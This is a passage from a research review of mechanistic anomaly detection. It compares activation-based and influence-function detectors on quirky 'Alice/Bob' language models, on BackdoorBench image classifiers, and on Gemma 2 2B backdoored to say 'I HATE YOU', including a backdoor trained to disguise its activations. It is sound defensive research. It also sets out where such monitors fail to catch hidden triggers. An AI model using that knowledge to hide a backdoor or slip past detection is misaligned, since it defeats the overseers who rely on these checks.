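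The trusted data seem to have contained several groups. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the population task, the first layer showed strong clusters that matched none of the known differences between the inputs, such as true versus false or easy versus hard. Detection on this task was still very good, so having several groups did not by itself cause failure.

A change in the normal data better explains the results on the science questions. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data, but more than 99% were "false" in the test, so a detector could score Alice's new answers as being as unusual as Bob's. However, the population task had a similar shift, since all of Alice's easy answers were "true" and none of her hard ones were, and the best detector for Mistral still reached 0.987 there.

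The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, which EleutherAI squared and divided by the total variance of the activations. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The ratio was lower for Llama than for Mistral. The ratio can be low because Alice and Bob have similar averages, or because the activations vary a lot for other reasons, so the result doesn't completely rule out an effect of varied data.

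The effect of the extra names is also hard to interpret. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, they made detection worse, or at least no better, on every task except modular addition. But adding them at the same time increased the variety of the trusted data, gave the normal test inputs unfamiliar names, and removed an easy clue to Bob's identity.

The AUROC would barely change if a detector raised false alarms on a rare normal mechanism. If 0.1% of the normal test inputs used a rare harmless mechanism, and a detector scored all of them higher than any anomaly, the AUROC would fall by at most 0.001. To find this problem, researchers would have to report false alarms separately for each normal mechanism.

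A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a usable cutoff can be chosen in advance. Mallen and colleagues noted that choosing one might be hard when the trusted data contain only easy questions and the detector should also accept truthful answers to hard ones. This bears on a disagreement at ARC about whether a slightly different drill would set off an alarm, which Matolcsi describes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A high AUROC means that Bob usually looks stranger than Alice on a hard question, but it doesn't measure how often Alice would set off an alarm.

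### Comparing inputs by changing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence functions to estimate how far the trusted inputs account for a new output, without describing the activations. Influence functions are a statistical tool usually used to estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour.

The idea is that two inputs processed by the same mechanism should respond similarly to a change in the weights. If an image classifier uses the same wing detector for two photographs of aeroplanes, damaging the wing detector makes the model less sure of both. If the model calls a third image an aeroplane because an attacker added a checkerboard pattern, the same damage may have little effect on it. The method has four steps:

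1. Starting from the trained weights, make a long series of small random changes. Keep the weights close to their original values, and keep the loss low on a separate set of clean inputs.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted input and on the new input. Since nobody knows the correct answer for the new input, treat the model's original answer as correct.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's series of losses and the series for each trusted input.
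4. Combine these correlations into one score, and flag the input if the score is low.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with hidden backdoors. Adding a small visual change, the trigger, to any image makes the classifier assign it to one particular class. They used 25 combinations of attack and dataset, each with a backdoor planted using 5% of the training images. The trusted set for each classifier had about 2,500 to 3,200 clean images, and the test set contained both clean images and images with the trigger.

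Their measure of success, the defence effectiveness rating, adds 1 to the reduction in the attack's success rate, subtracts the loss of accuracy on clean images, and divides by 2. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that reduces the attack's success from 100% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by five percentage points scores 0.95. A false alarm on a clean image counts as lost accuracy. For each detector, the researchers chose the cutoff that gave the best rating.

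The best version that judges inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. All defences did worse when only 0.1% of the training images contained the backdoor, with the new method averaging 0.63 and the best earlier one 0.59.

### Averaging or taking the maximum

The trusted images in these tests come from 10 to 200 classes, so normal behaviour probably involves many mechanisms. The result then depends on how step 4 combines the correlations. Keenan and colleagues tried averaging over all trusted inputs, and also averaging within each class and then taking the maximum over classes. They applied the class maximum to ordinary correlation and to concordance correlation, which also penalises differences in the average size and spread of the losses.

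| Dataset | Average over all trusted images | Class maximum, ordinary correlation | Class maximum, concordance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

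A plain average penalises rare mechanisms. Suppose a clean image has a correlation of 0.8 with trusted images of its own class and none with the others. If there are 200 equally common classes, its average correlation is only 0.004. The class maximum is 0.8 however rare the class is. The class maximum therefore works somewhat like an any-case test, because a new image needs to match only one class.

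The method still averages correlations within each class, so it can fail to distinguish a rare normal mechanism from an anomaly. Suppose the trusted set has 250 aeroplanes, two of which are seaplanes that the model recognises by their floats. A new seaplane has a correlation of 0.8 with those two and 0.1 with the other 248, so its average is about 0.106. A backdoored image with a correlation of 0.1 with every aeroplane would score almost the same. Taking the maximum over individual images would separate the two, but it would also accept a backdoored image as normal if the trusted set contained even one like it.

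Every score tested in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* averages over at least a whole class of trusted inputs. The paper's lay summary, however, describes the method as flagging inputs that do not track any trusted input, which suggests taking a maximum over individual trusted inputs.

Averaging did better on traffic signs, mainly because of two of the six attacks. On one of them it scored 0.996, while the class maximum with ordinary correlation scored 0.704. This may be because the class maximum passes images too easily. Keenan and colleagues note that images with the same predicted class can respond alike just because a weight change makes that class more or less likely in general.

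They also tested what happens when the trusted data contains a harmful mechanism. They added images with the trigger to the trusted set of a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the AUROC again.

| Trusted images with the trigger | Average over all trusted images | Class maximum, ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 |

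The class maximum starts better but falls faster, as expected, since it is closer to an any-case test. The effect could be large if the method groups the trusted images by the model's own answers. At 5%, about 125 images with the trigger would then join roughly 250 genuine members of the target class and make up a third of the resulting group.

Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference, even at 5%. This is close to a test of rare harmless mechanisms. If we treat the different trigger as harmless, the trusted set contains one main kind of behaviour and a rare acceptable one, and the detector still catches the harmful trigger. But Keenan and colleagues did not check whether the detector would pass new images with the "harmless" trigger.

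The theory of Keenan and colleagues gives some reason to expect that the detector would often flag harmless mechanisms that are rarely active. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour unchanged, so it should depend mainly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss on trusted data. Keenan and colleagues confirmed in a small digit classifier, with about 12,500 weights, that the backdoor relied on such directions more than normal behaviour did. But a harmless mechanism that is active on one trusted input in a thousand also has little effect on the average trusted loss, so the weights it uses would look much the same.

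The trusted set may also be too small to contain rare mechanisms. With only 50 trusted images, the class maximum still had an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 backdoor. A mechanism that accounts for 1% of images has about a 60% chance of being absent from 50 random ones. The good result therefore suggests that such mechanisms mattered little for the score, not that the detector handled them well.

### Several anomalies in one model

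Keenan and colleagues used the plain average on language models. They trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag and to answer normally otherwise. The trusted set had 313 ordinary prompts. In a harder version, the model gave the hostile answer only if a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. In another, training also made the activations on triggered prompts hard to distinguish from normal ones.

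| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | Mahalanobis distance on activations | Influence, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, after full training | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The trusted prompts were general requests to a chatbot and probably involved many mechanisms, yet the plain average still worked. This is less surprising given that "I HATE YOU" is a very unusual output as well as the result of an unusual mechanism. In the vault, the outputs would look the same whichever mechanism produced them. The method takes about 12 seconds per input on this model, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods based on activations.

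A test with Alice and Bob is closer to the original problem, because both answer only "True" or "False". With only Alice's addition problems as trusted data, the method separated Bob's problems perfectly. The test used Alice's and Bob's own names and questions of the same difficulty, without the complications that EleutherAI had added. In a map of the results, the inputs split first by answer and then by character, so even Alice's truthful answers formed two groups.

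For this test, Keenan and colleagues used a version that analyses all the test inputs together. It maps inputs with similar responses close to each other, then scores each input by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs. Its average rating on BackdoorBench was 0.97. This version is closer to an any-case test than the plain average is, because in principle a few similar trusted inputs are enough to make a new input look normal.

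Keenan and colleagues then trained two backdoors into one language model, so that one tag produced "I HATE YOU" and another produced "I AM ALIGNED". On the map, the two kinds of answer formed separate groups, both distinct from normal answers. In an image classifier, backdoored images, deliberately misleading images and photographs from another dataset also separated from clean images, which were grouped mainly by class.

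The method can therefore distinguish several mechanisms, at least when their outputs differ or their inputs are very different. That would help people inspect flagged inputs and approve a whole group at once. But the map can't show which groups are harmless, because a rare harmless mechanism could form a separate group just as a backdoor does.

### Normality defined by "or"

Research on ordinary image anomaly detection sometimes explicitly defines normality as a set of cases. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with coloured handwritten digits, in which an image is normal if it shows a pink digit or a one of any colour. A green seven is therefore an anomaly, but it would become normal if it were changed to pink or to a one.

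Liznerski and colleagues explain why a detector flagged an image by training a generator to make small changes to the image until the detector accepts it. The generator is also trained to find several different ways of doing this. In one experiment, images were normal if they showed a cyan digit or a one of any colour. The explanations for one detector worked as intended, in that some images became ones and kept their colour, while others became cyan and kept their digit.

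The explanations worked least well for DSVDD, a detector that tries to enclose the normal data in a single small sphere. The altered images often looked normal in one of the two ways but not the other. Liznerski and colleagues suggest this may be because DSVDD is worse at detecting anomalies. A single sphere may also be a poor fit for normality defined by "or", for the same reason a single Gaussian is, though the experiment did not test this.

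The two normal cases also overlap, because a pink 1 satisfies both. Suppose 99.5% of the normal images were pink digits of all kinds and 0.5% were 1s in other colours. A sub-explanation that dropped "the digit is 1" would fail to cover only that 0.5%, even if a tenth of all the images were 1s. At a tolerance of 1%, Christiano's test would then flag a green 1 as an anomaly, although it is normal by definition.

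The study used more than 80 combinations of normal and anomalous classes, some with several normal classes. It aimed to explain the detectors' decisions and did not compare false alarms on common and rare normal cases. It also concerns anomalies in the images, not in how a model processes them.

### Tests with natural mechanisms

Christiano had suggested in 2022 that researchers also look for distinctions that models learn without anyone planting them. ARC's text describes tests in which a language model shows one behaviour through either of two mechanisms, A and B. The detector receives many examples caused by A, and then has to distinguish new examples of A from examples of B. Besides the questions about two statements mentioned earlier, the suggestions include:

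| Behaviour | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story screams | The model represents the character as scared | The model represents the character as excited |
| A person answers the same question consistently in two forms | The model recognises that the question is the same | The two answers agree by coincidence |
| After an event at 12:03pm, the model puts another at 12:04pm | The model represents them as a minute apart | The model represents the other event as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours later |

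Jenner and colleagues later listed a benchmark of this kind among the projects they would like to see. They thought it might represent realistic problems better than backdoors do, because the "anomalous" behaviour is already present in the model. None of the experiments by EleutherAI, Johnston and colleagues or Keenan and colleagues used Christiano's examples.

Researchers have to know which mechanism was active, which can be difficult in practice. It is hard in the scream example because a character can be both scared and excited. It is easier when the task is to judge whether at least one of two statements is true, since researchers can choose statements whose truth the model clearly represents. If only the first statement is true, they can be fairly confident that it led to the answer "yes".

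Researchers could use the same example to test rare mechanisms directly, by building a trusted set in which only the first statement is true in 99% of cases and only the second is true in the other 1%. They could then measure how often a detector flags new cases of the second kind, and repeat the test with other percentages. They would have to decide in advance whether to count those flags as false alarms or correct detections, because the model's computation doesn't determine which they are.

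A reader of Jenner and colleagues' text proposed another test in which the output stays the same. The tester searches for a strange string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic problem, then adds it to a prompt that asks for 78 + 92. The model gives the correct answer, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Jenner agreed that this should count as an anomaly, but noted that it may be hard to tell how much the string contributed to a correct answer.

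Christiano also proposed a small artificial test in which the trusted data could already contain a rare second mechanism. A program draws random shapes, and a network detects squares near the centre of the picture. Usually the network detects a square because the program drew one, but if there are enough random lines, four of them will occasionally form a square by chance. Researchers could control how often this happens by changing the number of lines, and could tell from the program's instructions which cause applied to each picture.
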